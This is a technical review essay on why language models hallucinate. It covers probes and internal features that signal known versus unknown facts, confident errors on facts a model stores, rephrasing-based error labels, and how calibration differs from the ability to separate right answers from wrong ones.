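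For subjects absent from its training data, the probe's predictions correlated with the models' actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Visits to a subject's Wikipedia page correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32, so the probe was detecting much more than fame. When Gottesman and Geva trained one model further on Wikipedia articles about some of the subjects, the probe's scores for those subjects rose, as expected if the scores reflect knowledge.

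Their probe gives only one score per subject, however, so it cannot show that a model can recall where Marwede was born but not who taught her. Aijaz and colleagues fitted a probe to individual facts instead. They ran each question through the model and recorded the activations at the last token before the answer would begin. For each of three models, they used 5,000 questions, half on known facts and half on facts the model had got wrong all eight times.

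The probe's AUROC was 0.953 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 for Gemma-4-31B. This means it would rank a random known fact above a random unknown one 89% to 95% of the time. Aijaz and colleagues suggest that larger models store what they know in a form that is harder for a simple probe to read. But they tested only three models, and each probe had to separate the facts its own model knew from those it didn't. A larger model probably knows more of the obscure facts, which could make its known facts harder to tell from unknown ones, however it stores them.

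A probe might also succeed by relying on features of the question that are unrelated to the model's knowledge. To test for this, Aijaz and colleagues tried predicting the labels from superficial features. Question length gave an AUROC of at most 0.58 and topic popularity at most 0.60, both slightly above chance. Comparing questions of equal length lowered the probe's AUROC for Gemma-4-31B from 0.890 to 0.831, so length may explain a small part of its success. Shuffling the labels lowered the AUROC to about 0.5, as expected. Using activations from the model's input layer did the same, but that check is weak because the last token before an answer is the same formatting marker for every question and carries no information about the question until later layers.

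The controls do not account for the kind of fact a question asks for. If a model is worse at dates than at countries, a probe could do well by recognising questions about dates. The published figures also come from the easiest comparison, since the researchers left out weak facts and used equal numbers of known and unknown ones. Aijaz and colleagues estimate that using a probe, followed by four samples on the remaining facts, would reduce the computation for Gemma-4-12B to about three machine-hours, but they have not tested how well the probe works on the full collection.

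### Signals for familiar names

A probe shows that activations contain information about what a model knows, but not that the model uses it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signals that affect what a model does. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into many separate patterns, only a few of which are active at any one time. Many of these patterns correspond to something a person can recognise.

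Researchers asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched the models' internal activity for patterns that appeared for only one of the two groups. One pattern was active on "LeBron James" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on the unfamiliar "Wilson Brown" and the invented "Turquoise Submarine". Each pattern separated known from unknown subjects in all four categories, and the researchers found similar patterns in Llama 3.1 8B.

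Changing the strength of these patterns changed the models' behaviour. When Ferrando and colleagues amplified the "unknown" pattern in the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B, it declined almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar subjects, and even one about a famous basketball player. Amplifying the "known" pattern had a smaller effect on overall refusals, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously said it could not identify. The "unknown" pattern seems to work partly by making later parts of the model draw less on the subject's name, where they would normally find the facts.

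The researchers had found both patterns in the base model, before any training to decline questions. This suggests that the later training taught the assistant to use a distinction the base model could already draw, but the assistant did not learn to use it everywhere. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a subject, it leaned towards "yes" even for subjects it had got entirely wrong.

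In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in a commercial assistant, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, by tracing which internal patterns led to which others as the model produced an answer. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model declined unfamiliar questions by default, but "known entity" signals could override this. Claude declined to answer about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but began making things up when the researchers artificially added a signal of familiarity. This evidence is less systematic than Ferrando and colleagues' experiments. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes.

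Both groups' findings suggest that confident errors can arise when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact it is asked for. If Marwede's name is familiar enough to switch off the tendency to decline, the model will name a teacher for her whether or not it has learned who taught her. The summary of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists "misfires" of this mechanism as a possible cause of hallucinations, here meaning false answers given instead of an admission of ignorance. Ferrando and colleagues counted a subject as known if the model got just two facts about it right, so the model could still lack other facts about a "known" subject.

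Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for signals that a particular answer would be right or wrong. In an older assistant, Gemma 2B, they found a pattern active on text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause investigators had not established. The pattern was also stronger before wrong answers than before right ones, but it separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.73. Recognising an unfamiliar name appears to be easier than predicting an error about a familiar one.

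### Searching with new questions

All these methods need a list of questions with known answers, and a fixed list can miss whole areas that the model doesn't know. Wang and Lu train a program to search for the boundary of a model's knowledge. A stronger model, GLM-4-9B, writes questions and a smaller one answers them. After each answer, the program measures the entropy of the smaller model's token probabilities. Its reward is the change in entropy since the previous answer, so it learns to move between questions that the smaller model answers confidently and questions that it doesn't.

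Wang and Lu place questions with an entropy of 40 or less inside the boundary and those with 170 or more beyond it. Only about 20% of some 2,000 answers fell in between, which they take as evidence that the boundary is sharp. Their examples suggest that the split may instead reflect the type of question. Those inside the boundary are factual, such as which treaty ended the Russo-Persian War, while those beyond it are questions such as "Are there limits to human creativity?", which has no single right answer for a model to know.

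The scale of the scores also supports this. Even if a model gave 100,000 possible tokens equal probability, the entropy of its next token would be only about 11.5. Scores near 200 must therefore be totals over many tokens, and longer answers will tend to score higher. The gap between 40 and 170 may mostly separate short answers from essays. The treaty question is also ambiguous, despite its low score. Russia and Persia fought several wars that ended in different treaties, so a model that confidently names one treaty may have overlooked the ambiguity. An adaptive search is promising, but the program would need to check whether answers are true and ask only questions with short, definite answers.

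*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes into account whether answers are true. Its 1,200 questions are divided into four zones. Zone A contains questions from public collections about relatively well-known matters, and zone B contains questions about less prominent ones. Zone C contains public questions altered to be more confusing, for example by first suggesting a plausible wrong answer. Zone D has 240 questions that a model should decline to answer. Some ask about invented people or objects, such as the artist behind a mural in a fictitious town hall. Others combine plausible elements into a connection that no source supports, or leave out the information needed to choose an answer, such as a question about which of two identical folders was moved.

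Results from zone D mean little without results from the other zones. Qwen3-8B declined every question in zone D, but also declined 36% of the questions it should have answered. Qwen3.5-9B declined 92% of zone D and only 6% of the rest, which made it the best of the nine models overall, although it answered fewer than half of the answerable questions correctly. The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. Llama-3-8B declined 11% of zone D under the standard instructions and 73% under a shorter version, while its accuracy on the other zones fell only from 41% to 37%. Its parameters were the same in both tests, so most of the change was in its willingness to answer, not in what it knew.

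Meng and colleagues also found that a model could recognise zone D questions from their wording alone. A simple classifier that used only words and letter sequences distinguished them from the other questions with an AUROC of 0.98, helped by words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival". A model might therefore decline these questions because they sound invented. A more fundamental limitation is that the questions have no answers, so zone D tests only part of whether a model knows its limits. A model might learn to decline such questions and still guess confidently about a real botanist it had never read about.

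### Is an unknown fact missing or out of reach?

When a model fails eight times to name Marwede's teacher, the name may be absent from its parameters, or it may be stored there but the model can't retrieve it. Aijaz and colleagues favour the first explanation. For between 91% and 98% of the facts they labelled unknown, none of the eight tries produced a right answer. If models often stored such facts but had trouble recalling them, the right answer would probably turn up by chance more often.

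In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) show why this argument is weaker than it looks. They asked three small open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. For 56% of the questions, none of the answers was right.

Gekhman and colleagues then tested whether the models could recognise a right answer that they had not produced. Under their definition, a model knows a fact to the extent that it ranks right answers above wrong ones. If a question has two acceptable forms of the right answer and four wrong answers, there are eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. A scoring method that puts the right answer higher in six of those pairs gives a knowledge score of 6/8, or 0.75. The method can be external, using the probability the model gives to each answer or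 its response when asked whether the answer is true. It can also be internal, using a probe that reads the model's activations as it processes the question with a proposed answer. If the probe ranks answers better than any external method does, the model has what they call hidden knowledge.

The probe did better for all three models, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. This is consistent with an earlier finding in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) that models' activations contain more information about the truth of their answers than researchers had recognised.

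One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.012. The intended answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples. Yet the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, "Volvo" second and every wrong answer below them. The error looked like an honest mistake from the model's samples, but its activations contained information that pointed to the right answer.

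For some questions, the model never produced a right answer in any form. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the list of candidates by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer for 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those the model had never answered correctly. Eight failures therefore can't establish that a fact is absent, since even a thousand can't.

Ranking the right answer first shows less knowledge than recalling it, though. In the Volvo example, the probe gave its top answer a score of only 0.465, which means that even this answer was rated slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The right answer could also rank first by luck. If a model has produced only five different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the right one first one time in six. Luck is less likely when there are many wrong answers, and Gekhman and colleagues sampled a thousand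 times partly to find many plausible ones. They also trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have learned these answers during its own training.

Aijaz and colleagues' probe predicts whether a model will succeed on a question, without being given a proposed answer. It therefore can't show whether a fact is missing or inaccessible, since the model could fail in the same way in both cases. They acknowledge that their evidence can't distinguish the two, but argue that the distinction makes no practical difference if the model never produces the right answer.

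The balance between facts a model lacks and facts it has stored but can't recall probably depends on the model. In the small models that Gekhman and colleagues tested, the probe failed to rank the right answer first for about five in six of the questions that the model had never got right, which is consistent with most of those facts being absent. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro, a far stronger model, had stored about 35% of the facts from little-read Wikipedia pages but couldn't recall them directly, and had failed to store only 5.5%. These figures are only roughly comparable because Gekhman and colleagues tested storage by ranking a list of answers, while Calderon and colleagues tested it by having the model complete an original passage.

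Yona and colleagues' first remedy, giving models more knowledge, therefore covers both storing more facts and recalling stored facts better. A small model that has never stored who taught Marwede needs more facts or more room for them. A large model may have stored the answer and need only a better way to recall it. Letting a model reason before it answers already recovers some such facts. Until the model can produce the answer, it should express doubt in either case, because a stored fact that it can't recall doesn't help the person asking.

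## Can a model be sure and wrong about something it knows?

Yona and colleagues write that honest mistakes are "addressable only through continued knowledge expansion", meaning that the model has to encode more facts. This follows if a model makes honest mistakes because it lacks the right answer. But a model could also store the right answer, give it reliably when asked one way, and strongly favour a wrong answer when asked another. Adding facts would not fix that error, because the model already has the fact it needs.

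*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found that several small models can be confidently wrong about things they know. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) then sorted wrong answers into four kinds, by whether the model knows the right answer and how certain it is of the wrong one.

| | Model knows the right answer | Model doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty | Certainty misalignment | Uninformed guess |
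| Low certainty | Hesitation | Informed hedging |

The name "informed hedging" is misleading because certainty here means intrinsic confidence, and the answer need not contain a hedge. If the answer shows no sign of doubt, both kinds of high-certainty error are honest mistakes, and both kinds of low-certainty error are overstated errors. Yona and colleagues' claim fits the uninformed guess but not certainty misalignment, which is an honest mistake about something the model knows.

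### Wrong answers to known questions

Simhi and colleagues tested what three open-weight models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, know, using two collections of short factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For each question, they showed the model three solved examples, then took one answer at a temperature of zero and five more at 0.5. A question counted as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if all six were wrong. They left out the rest, which made up fewer than 6% of questions. Each model knew about two-thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and about a third of those in Natural Questions.

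They then asked the known questions again with some extra text in front, of four kinds:

- Truthful: instructions to be accurate, such as "Deliver answers that are both truthful and exact."
- Persona: requests for help in the voice of a character, such as a nervous student or an elderly grandmother.
- Alice-Bob: a story, with a few spelling mistakes, in which the weaker of two students only needs to pass a test.
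- Realistic: mostly ordinary requests, such as "Please help me with the next questions!"

None of this changes the right answer, but the models now got 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7% to 14% of the known Natural Questions. Mistral, which had placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean six times out of six, placed it in the Pacific when instructed to be factual and precise. A model might answer wrongly in the Alice-Bob story because it is playing a weak student, but that can't explain the errors under the truthful instructions, which were almost as common. The extra text may not be the only cause, because the researchers also cut the solved examples from three to one.

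These errors are a small part of the total. Of every 100 TriviaQA questions, Mistral knew the answers to about 65 and didn't know the answers to about 32. With the realistic prompts, it got about three of the known ones wrong. For Natural Questions, it didn't know the answers to 64 of every 100 and again got about three of the known ones wrong. By this strict test of knowledge, errors from ignorance outnumber errors made despite knowing the answer by at least ten to one.

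### Recovering the answer by steering

The labels depend on six answers to one form of prompt, so Simhi and colleagues checked them by steering, or changing a model's activations while it answers. Steering adds no facts, so if the labels are right, it should correct many errors on questions labeled known and few on those labeled unknown.

They recorded the activations at the last token of each answer and averaged them separately for right and wrong answers. Subtracting the wrong average from the right one gives a direction that points roughly from error towards truth. They then selected the 48 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, whose activations best separated right answers from wrong ones, and added five times this difference to the model's activations in those heads.

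According to their summary, steering corrected up to 22% of the errors on known questions and less than 8% of those on unknown questions. The full results vary more. On Natural Questions, steering corrected 23% of Mistral's errors on known questions with the realistic prompts, but only 7% of Gemma's in the Alice-Bob story. That is close to the 5% it corrected on questions Gemma didn't know. Steering turned at most 7% of right answers into wrong ones.

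The gap is good evidence that the two groups of errors differ. But steering is a poor repair, since even at its best it corrected fewer than a quarter of the errors models made despite knowing the answer. It also occasionally worked on "unknown" questions, which suggests that the models had stored some of those facts.

### How sure were the models?

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and entropy over meanings. They counted an answer as certain if its certainty was above a threshold, which they chose to minimize the total number of wrong answers above it and right answers below it. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which gave a stricter threshold than the natural mix.

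Suppose four wrong answers have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and four right ones have 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.5 misclassifies only the wrong answer at 0.9, and no other threshold does better. One in four wrong answers therefore counts as certain.

Across the models, question sets and measures, 9% to 43% of errors on known questions counted as certain. On Natural Questions, about 9% of Mistral's answers to questions it knew were wrong, and about 40% of those errors counted as certain by token probability. Mistral therefore made honest mistakes on roughly 4% of the questions it knew. The corresponding figure for TriviaQA is about 1%. Using entropy over meanings, the measure closest to intrinsic confidence as defined here, roughly halves the Natural Questions figure and cuts the TriviaQA figure by about a third.

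The threshold for counting an answer as "certain" is also fairly low. In one test in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, the best threshold for Mistral was a probability of about 0.5, and about 20% of its errors exceeded it. In the version of Mistral trained as an assistant, about 20% of errors had a probability of 0.9 or more, so its errors were much harder to tell from its right answers. Simhi and colleagues found no sign that larger models do better, at least up to 27 billion parameters. Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more.

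The same confident errors seem to recur on certain questions. Simhi and colleagues compared the errors that models made with certainty on Natural Questions under different realistic prompts. When certainty was measured by token probability, these errors overlapped by 26% to 41% on average, depending on the model, whereas random groups of errors of the same size overlapped by 5% to 14%.

Some of those questions may have two right answers. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* gives six examples of certain errors, and at least two may not be errors. Asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, a model switched from June Lockhart, who played her in the 1960s series, to Molly Parker, who played her in the 2018 remake. Another model changed its term for the number of different species in an area from "biodiversity" to "species richness", which is more exact. The researchers had removed 10% to 45% of apparent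 errors to avoid such cases, and a manual check of 40 errors in *HACK* found only one that was actually a right answer. But the model is likely to be sure of the right answers that the grading missed, so these may be more common among the certain errors than in a random sample.

### Sure under one wording

We should also be careful about calling these mistakes honest because the label can depend on which prompt wordings researchers sample. Suppose Mistral names the Pacific in all ten tries with the extra instruction, and the Indian Ocean in all ten without it. Its intrinsic confidence is 1 within each set of ten, but pooling the twenty answers lowers it to 0.5 for each ocean. The same error is therefore an honest mistake if researchers sample under one wording and an overstated error if they sample under both.

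All the errors that Simhi and colleagues class as certainty misalignment depend on the prompt, because their method selects questions that a model gets right under one prompt and wrong under another. A developer could find such questions by varying the wording, then teach the model to hedge on them without teaching it new facts or improving its recall.

Methods that look for doubt under a single wording do badly on these errors. Simhi and colleagues tested several methods that try to make a model decline to answer when it is about to be wrong, and scored each by the share of honest mistakes despite knowledge that it caught. Prompts that asked the model to reflect on its answer, and similar prompts, did worst. Methods based on certainty did somewhat better, but much worse than on errors in general. That drop was almost inevitable, since the researchers had picked these errors for their high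 certainty.

A probe trained on the model's activations did almost as well on these errors as on others, which suggests that the activations contain signs of a mistake even when the model strongly favours the wrong answer. Simhi and colleagues then trained a probe on a set in which 65% of the examples were honest mistakes the model made despite knowing the answer. This probe beat the existing methods by only 1% to 5%, and it still missed many of the errors.

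### The rephrasing test

*HACK* starts with questions a model can answer correctly and looks for wordings that produce errors. Kim and colleagues, whose audit of definitions showed how loosely researchers use "hallucination", instead start with an error and look for a wording that corrects it.

Each question goes through many tries. The researchers combine up to 30 paraphrases with three instructions to answer briefly and five settings for how the software picks tokens. None of these adds a hint. If the model answers the original prompt correctly, the question gets no error label. Otherwise, it gets exactly one of three:

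- Semantic illusion: at least one try gives the right answer.
- Expressed uncertainty: no try gives the right answer, but at least one expresses doubt.
- Confabulation: every try gives a wrong answer, and none expresses doubt.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people say two when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for the false memories that some patients with brain damage report without meaning to deceive.

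Suppose again that Ilse Marwede was born in Stralsund, and that three models all get the original question wrong. The table shows a few tries by each model, the last with an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Ilse Marwede born? (original) | Lübeck | Lübeck | Lübeck |
| What is Ilse Marwede's birthplace? | Lübeck | Kiel | Lübeck |
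| In which town was Ilse Marwede born? | Stralsund | Lübeck | Lübeck |
| Original question, with the invitation | I don't know | Lübeck | I don't know |
| Label | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |

A single right answer is enough to make an error an illusion, so model A's error is an illusion even though the model also said "I don't know". The label depends only on whether the answers are right and whether they express doubt, so model B's error is a confabulation even though the model named two different towns. Because the answers don't have to agree, a confabulation can be either an honest mistake or an overstated error.

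Ten paraphrases give much the same labels as all 30, with an agreement of about 0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. More tries can change a confabulation into an illusion but never the reverse, because later tries can't undo a right answer. The share of confabulations is therefore an upper limit on the share of errors where the model can't answer correctly under any wording.

### What an invitation to doubt changes

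Kim and colleagues labelled the errors that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B made on questions from TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, with and without the invitation.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the invitation | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| With the invitation | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The invitation barely changed the share of illusions, as one would expect if it gives a model no new way to find the facts. At least five-sixths of the confabulations turned into expressions of uncertainty, as with model C.

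If the models' "I don't know" reflects real doubt, they overstated their confidence in these errors rather than making honest mistakes, and better wording could address the errors without new facts. The "I don't know" labels alone can't establish this, because the instruction supplied the phrase. A stronger test would compare how much the models' wrong answers varied on the questions where they switched to "I don't know" and on those where they didn't.

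### Fourteen methods, sorted by type of error

Kim and colleagues also reran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving each method only the original question. The table shows average results for the seven detectors that rely on uncertainty estimates.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hallucination score, without the invitation | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
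| Average hallucination score, with the invitation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Errors missed, without the invitation | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Errors missed, with the invitation | 50% | 36% | 31% |

When models are invited to express doubt, expressed uncertainty still gets the highest score, and the detectors miss half of the few confabulations that remain. The detectors were not given the invitation, so they did not get worse. The errors that no longer counted as confabulations were the easier ones to detect, and the remaining ones were those the models asserted in every try, even when invited to express doubt. Of all the errors in the study, these are the most likely to be honest mistakes. The 50% miss rate is only a rough average, especially as only 4% of errors still counted as confabulations.

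The difference between illusions and confabulations is larger for correction. Uncertainty-based methods that try to fix the errors they detect corrected about 30% of illusions and 4% of confabulations, or 2% with the invitation. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. This much higher rate supports the idea that confabulations need new facts, but these methods still usually failed to supply the fact the model was missing.

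This divide also appears for methods that do no rewording, such as those that alter how a model uses its activations, so it doesn't follow merely from defining confabulations as the errors that rewording can't fix. Kim and colleagues also found that uncertainty signals from inside the model detected confabulations best, while signals in the wording of the answer detected them worst.

### Knowledge or a lucky guess?

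By the rephrasing test, 62% of errors concern facts the model can recall. By the stricter test in *HACK*, errors on known questions made up about 9% of Mistral's errors on TriviaQA and 4% on Natural Questions. Most of the gap probably comes from how the two tests define knowing, though the models and questions also differ. *HACK* counts a fact as known only if the model gives six right answers out of six, while Kim and colleagues accept one out of many.

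One right answer among many tries can be luck. With ten paraphrases, three instructions and five settings, a model gets 150 tries at each question. If it had a 1% chance of guessing correctly each time, and the tries were independent, it would succeed at least once on 78% of questions. Real tries are not independent, which makes a lucky success less likely, but the calculation shows that the label requires little knowledge.

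Most illusions show slightly more than that minimum. Across 30 paraphrases, the median share of right answers was 0.17 for Gemma and 0.13 for Llama, or about five and four right answers. Whether that indicates knowledge depends on the question. A model picking at random among thousands of German towns would almost never name the right one five times out of 30. But there are only five oceans, so a model that guessed at random would place the Java Trench correctly one time in five. Under the rule used to map Arab cultural knowledge, which requires at least 25% right answers even for a "weak" fact, the typical illusion would count as unknown.

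Kim and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation, that the paraphrases gave the answer away. On average, the model assigned the right answer about the same probability after a paraphrase as after the original question, for both illusions and confabulations.

Calderon and colleagues use a middle standard and test much stronger models. They count a fact as encoded if the model, given the original passage as a cue, gets it right in more than half of eight tries. By this test, versions of GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not recall 25% to 33%.

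The figure for recall failures is high partly because the test of recall is demanding. For a fact to count as recalled, a model must answer each of four questions correctly on most tries. Two questions run in one direction, such as naming the club where Oasis played their first gig, and two run in reverse, such as naming Oasis when given the club. Models do worse in the reverse direction, even though they pick the right answer from a multiple-choice list equally well in both. A fact can therefore count as unrecalled even when the model answers the more usual question correctly. The test also doesn't measure how strongly the model favours its answers, so it can't show how many of these failures are honest mistakes.

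### Which mistakes need new facts?

If a model makes an honest mistake under every wording, even when it reasons first and even when it is given the original passage as a cue, it probably never stored the fact and needs new knowledge. Most of small models' confident errors about obscure facts are probably of this kind, because the large majority of their errors are on questions they never get right. If the model instead learned a false fact from a faulty obituary in its training data, the developer has to correct what it learned.

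If the model usually gives the right answer under another wording, as Mistral did with the Java Trench, the developer needs to make recall less sensitive to wording. Training can help, and so can reasoning, which recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models in Calderon and colleagues' study had encoded but could not recall directly. A right answer in one try out of six falls between the two cases, and the developer needs further tests, such as supplying the original passage, to tell a faint memory from a guess.

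Yona and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong unless "knowledge expansion" includes better recall of stored facts. Even then, "only" is too strong for mistakes that change with the wording of the question, because a model could learn to hedge when its answers disagree, without better recall.

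## Why can a well-calibrated model not pick out its own errors?

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gives its confidence as 60% every time, and gets 600 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated because it matches the share of correct answers. But since every answer has the same score, the score can't help find the 400 wrong ones. Anyone using it to withhold the errors would have to withhold every answer. Yona and colleagues use such a model to show that calibration does not imply discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, mention a weather forecaster who always announces the annual average chance of rain. These forecasts are calibrated but don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

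Real models are more confident in some answers than in others, which helps separate right answers from wrong ones, but any calibrated score between 0% and 100% still covers a mixture of both. Of ten answers that a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about three are wrong, and the score can't show which three because it is the same for all ten. Calibrated confidence separates right from wrong perfectly only if every score is either 0% or 100%.

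### A model with two levels of confidence

The table shows an invented model that is sometimes 90% confident and sometimes 52.5% confident.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 540 | 60 |
| 52.5% | 400 | 210 | 190 |
| Total | 1,000 | 750 | 250 |

Its confidence is again perfectly calibrated, because 540 is 90% of 600 and 210 is 52.5% of 400. To calculate its AUROC, pair each of the 750 right answers with each of the 250 wrong ones, which makes 187,500 pairs, and compare the scores in each pair:

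- The right answer has the higher score in 540 × 190 = 102,600 pairs.
- The scores are equal in 540 × 60 + 210 × 190 = 72,300 pairs. Each tie counts as half a success, which adds 36,150.
- The wrong answer has the higher score in 210 × 60 = 12,600 pairs, which count for nothing.

The AUROC is (102,600 + 36,150) / 187,500, or 0.74. For the model that always says 60%, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

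If the developer has the model refuse to answer whenever its confidence is 52.5%, the model gives 600 answers, 60 of them wrong. The error rate among the answers it gives falls from 25% to 10%, but it also withholds 210 of its 750 right answers, or 28%.

Correcting the confidence numbers would not solve this problem. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) points out that AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the answers, so any adjustment that keeps their order leaves it unchanged. If the model had said 99% and 80% instead of 90% and 52.5%, it would have been badly overconfident, but its AUROC would still have been 0.74. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers AUROC less useful than calibration for this reason, since a good AUROC doesn't show that the numbers mean anything. That objection is fair when a reader has to decide whether 90% is high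 enough to act on, but a developer choosing which answers to withhold depends on the ranking, which recalibration can't improve.

### What it costs to abstain

Yona and colleagues use the term "utility tax" for the right answers that a model must withhold to avoid errors. To estimate it, they simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with confidence scores that roughly matched the pattern Nakkiran and colleagues had found in real models. They then recalibrated the scores almost perfectly, so that poor calibration could not explain the result. The scores had an AUROC of 0.71, and cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the share discarded was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only when the AUROC reached about 0.95.

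Limiting errors means withholding more right answers than these figures suggest, because the paper's appendix defines the error rate as a share of all questions, including those the model refuses. At the 5% target, the simulated model answers 36% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and refuses the rest, so about 12% of the answers a user receives are wrong. The score distributions in the appendix imply that cutting this share to 5% would require withholding about 97% of the right answers.

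The same distinction matters for the model with two levels of confidence. After it refuses the lower group, its 60 remaining errors are 10% of the answers it gives but 6% of all questions. To cut its errors to 5% of all questions, it would also have to refuse a sixth of the upper group at random. It would then lose 300 right answers in total, or 40% of those it would give if it answered everything.

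In the simulation, the share of right answers that a model must withhold doesn't depend much on the distributions that Yona and colleagues chose. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the shares at the same three AUROCs are 52%, 27% and 7%. The share depends more on the starting error rate. If 60% of the answers were wrong initially, as can easily happen with rare facts, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 would have to withhold about 73% of its right answers to reach the same target.

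Two models with the same AUROC can also lose different shares of their right answers when they refuse questions to reach the same error rate. Suppose another calibrated model has a confidence of 0% in 120 answers, all wrong, and about 85% in the other 880, of which 750 are right. Its AUROC is also 0.74. If it refuses the 120, its errors fall from 25% to 13% of all questions and it loses no right answers, while the first model would lose 18% of its right answers to reach 13%. But to reach 5%, the second model would lose 62% of its right answers, compared with 40% for the first. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the share of right answers lost at every error rate instead of relying on AUROC alone.

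### How well do real models discriminate?

In the studies that Yona and colleagues collected, AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In one of these studies, Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which is entropy over meanings, and found an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy over wording, a probe, and asking the model whether its own answer was true all scored about 0.69 or 0.70. Farquhar and colleagues consider 0.79 a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors, because their test also included consistent errors, which it can't catch. But a developer who wants to withhold all errors has to deal with the consistent ones too.

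Yona and colleagues also cite a medical study by Savage and colleagues (2025), in which GPT-4 reached at most 0.79, and a study by Kang and colleagues (2025), in which GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. Yona and colleagues consider the biographies the closest of these tests to questions about rare facts. All these models are now old, and newer ones may score differently.

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) asked 33 models to answer questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and to state their confidence from 0 to 100. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities on two other sets of multiple-choice questions. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked models about changes in land use visible in satellite images. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language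 models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested models that assign a probability to the option they choose. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) used trivia questions with free-form answers.

| Questions | Models | Source of confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 33 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Stated number | 0.50–0.81 |
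| Multiple choice, from SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro | Four models answering without reasoning | Token probabilities | 0.62–0.80 |
| The same | The same | Stated level or number | 0.51–0.68 |
| Satellite images | Five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol | Stated number | 0.67–0.84 |
| Medical multiple choice | Six decision models, including GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Probability of chosen option | 0.78–0.90 |
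| Trivia | DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated number | 0.94–0.96 |

Most of these results are in or below the range Yona and colleagues found, even for recent models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.79 on the satellite questions and GPT-6 Sol scored 0.76, though those questions test reading images, not recalling facts. On the MMLU questions that Cacioli classed as factual recall, the 33 models averaged 0.70. Multiple-choice tests may understate discrimination somewhat, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and these lucky guesses count as correct answers with low confidence.

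The medical results show what better discrimination can achieve. GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave a probability of at least 90% to 979 of its 1,271 answers, and only 26 of those were wrong. Withholding the other 292 answers would reduce errors to 2% of all questions and lose less than a quarter of the right answers. That is a much smaller loss than in Yona and colleagues' simulation, but choosing among medical options is easier than naming an obscure fact unaided.

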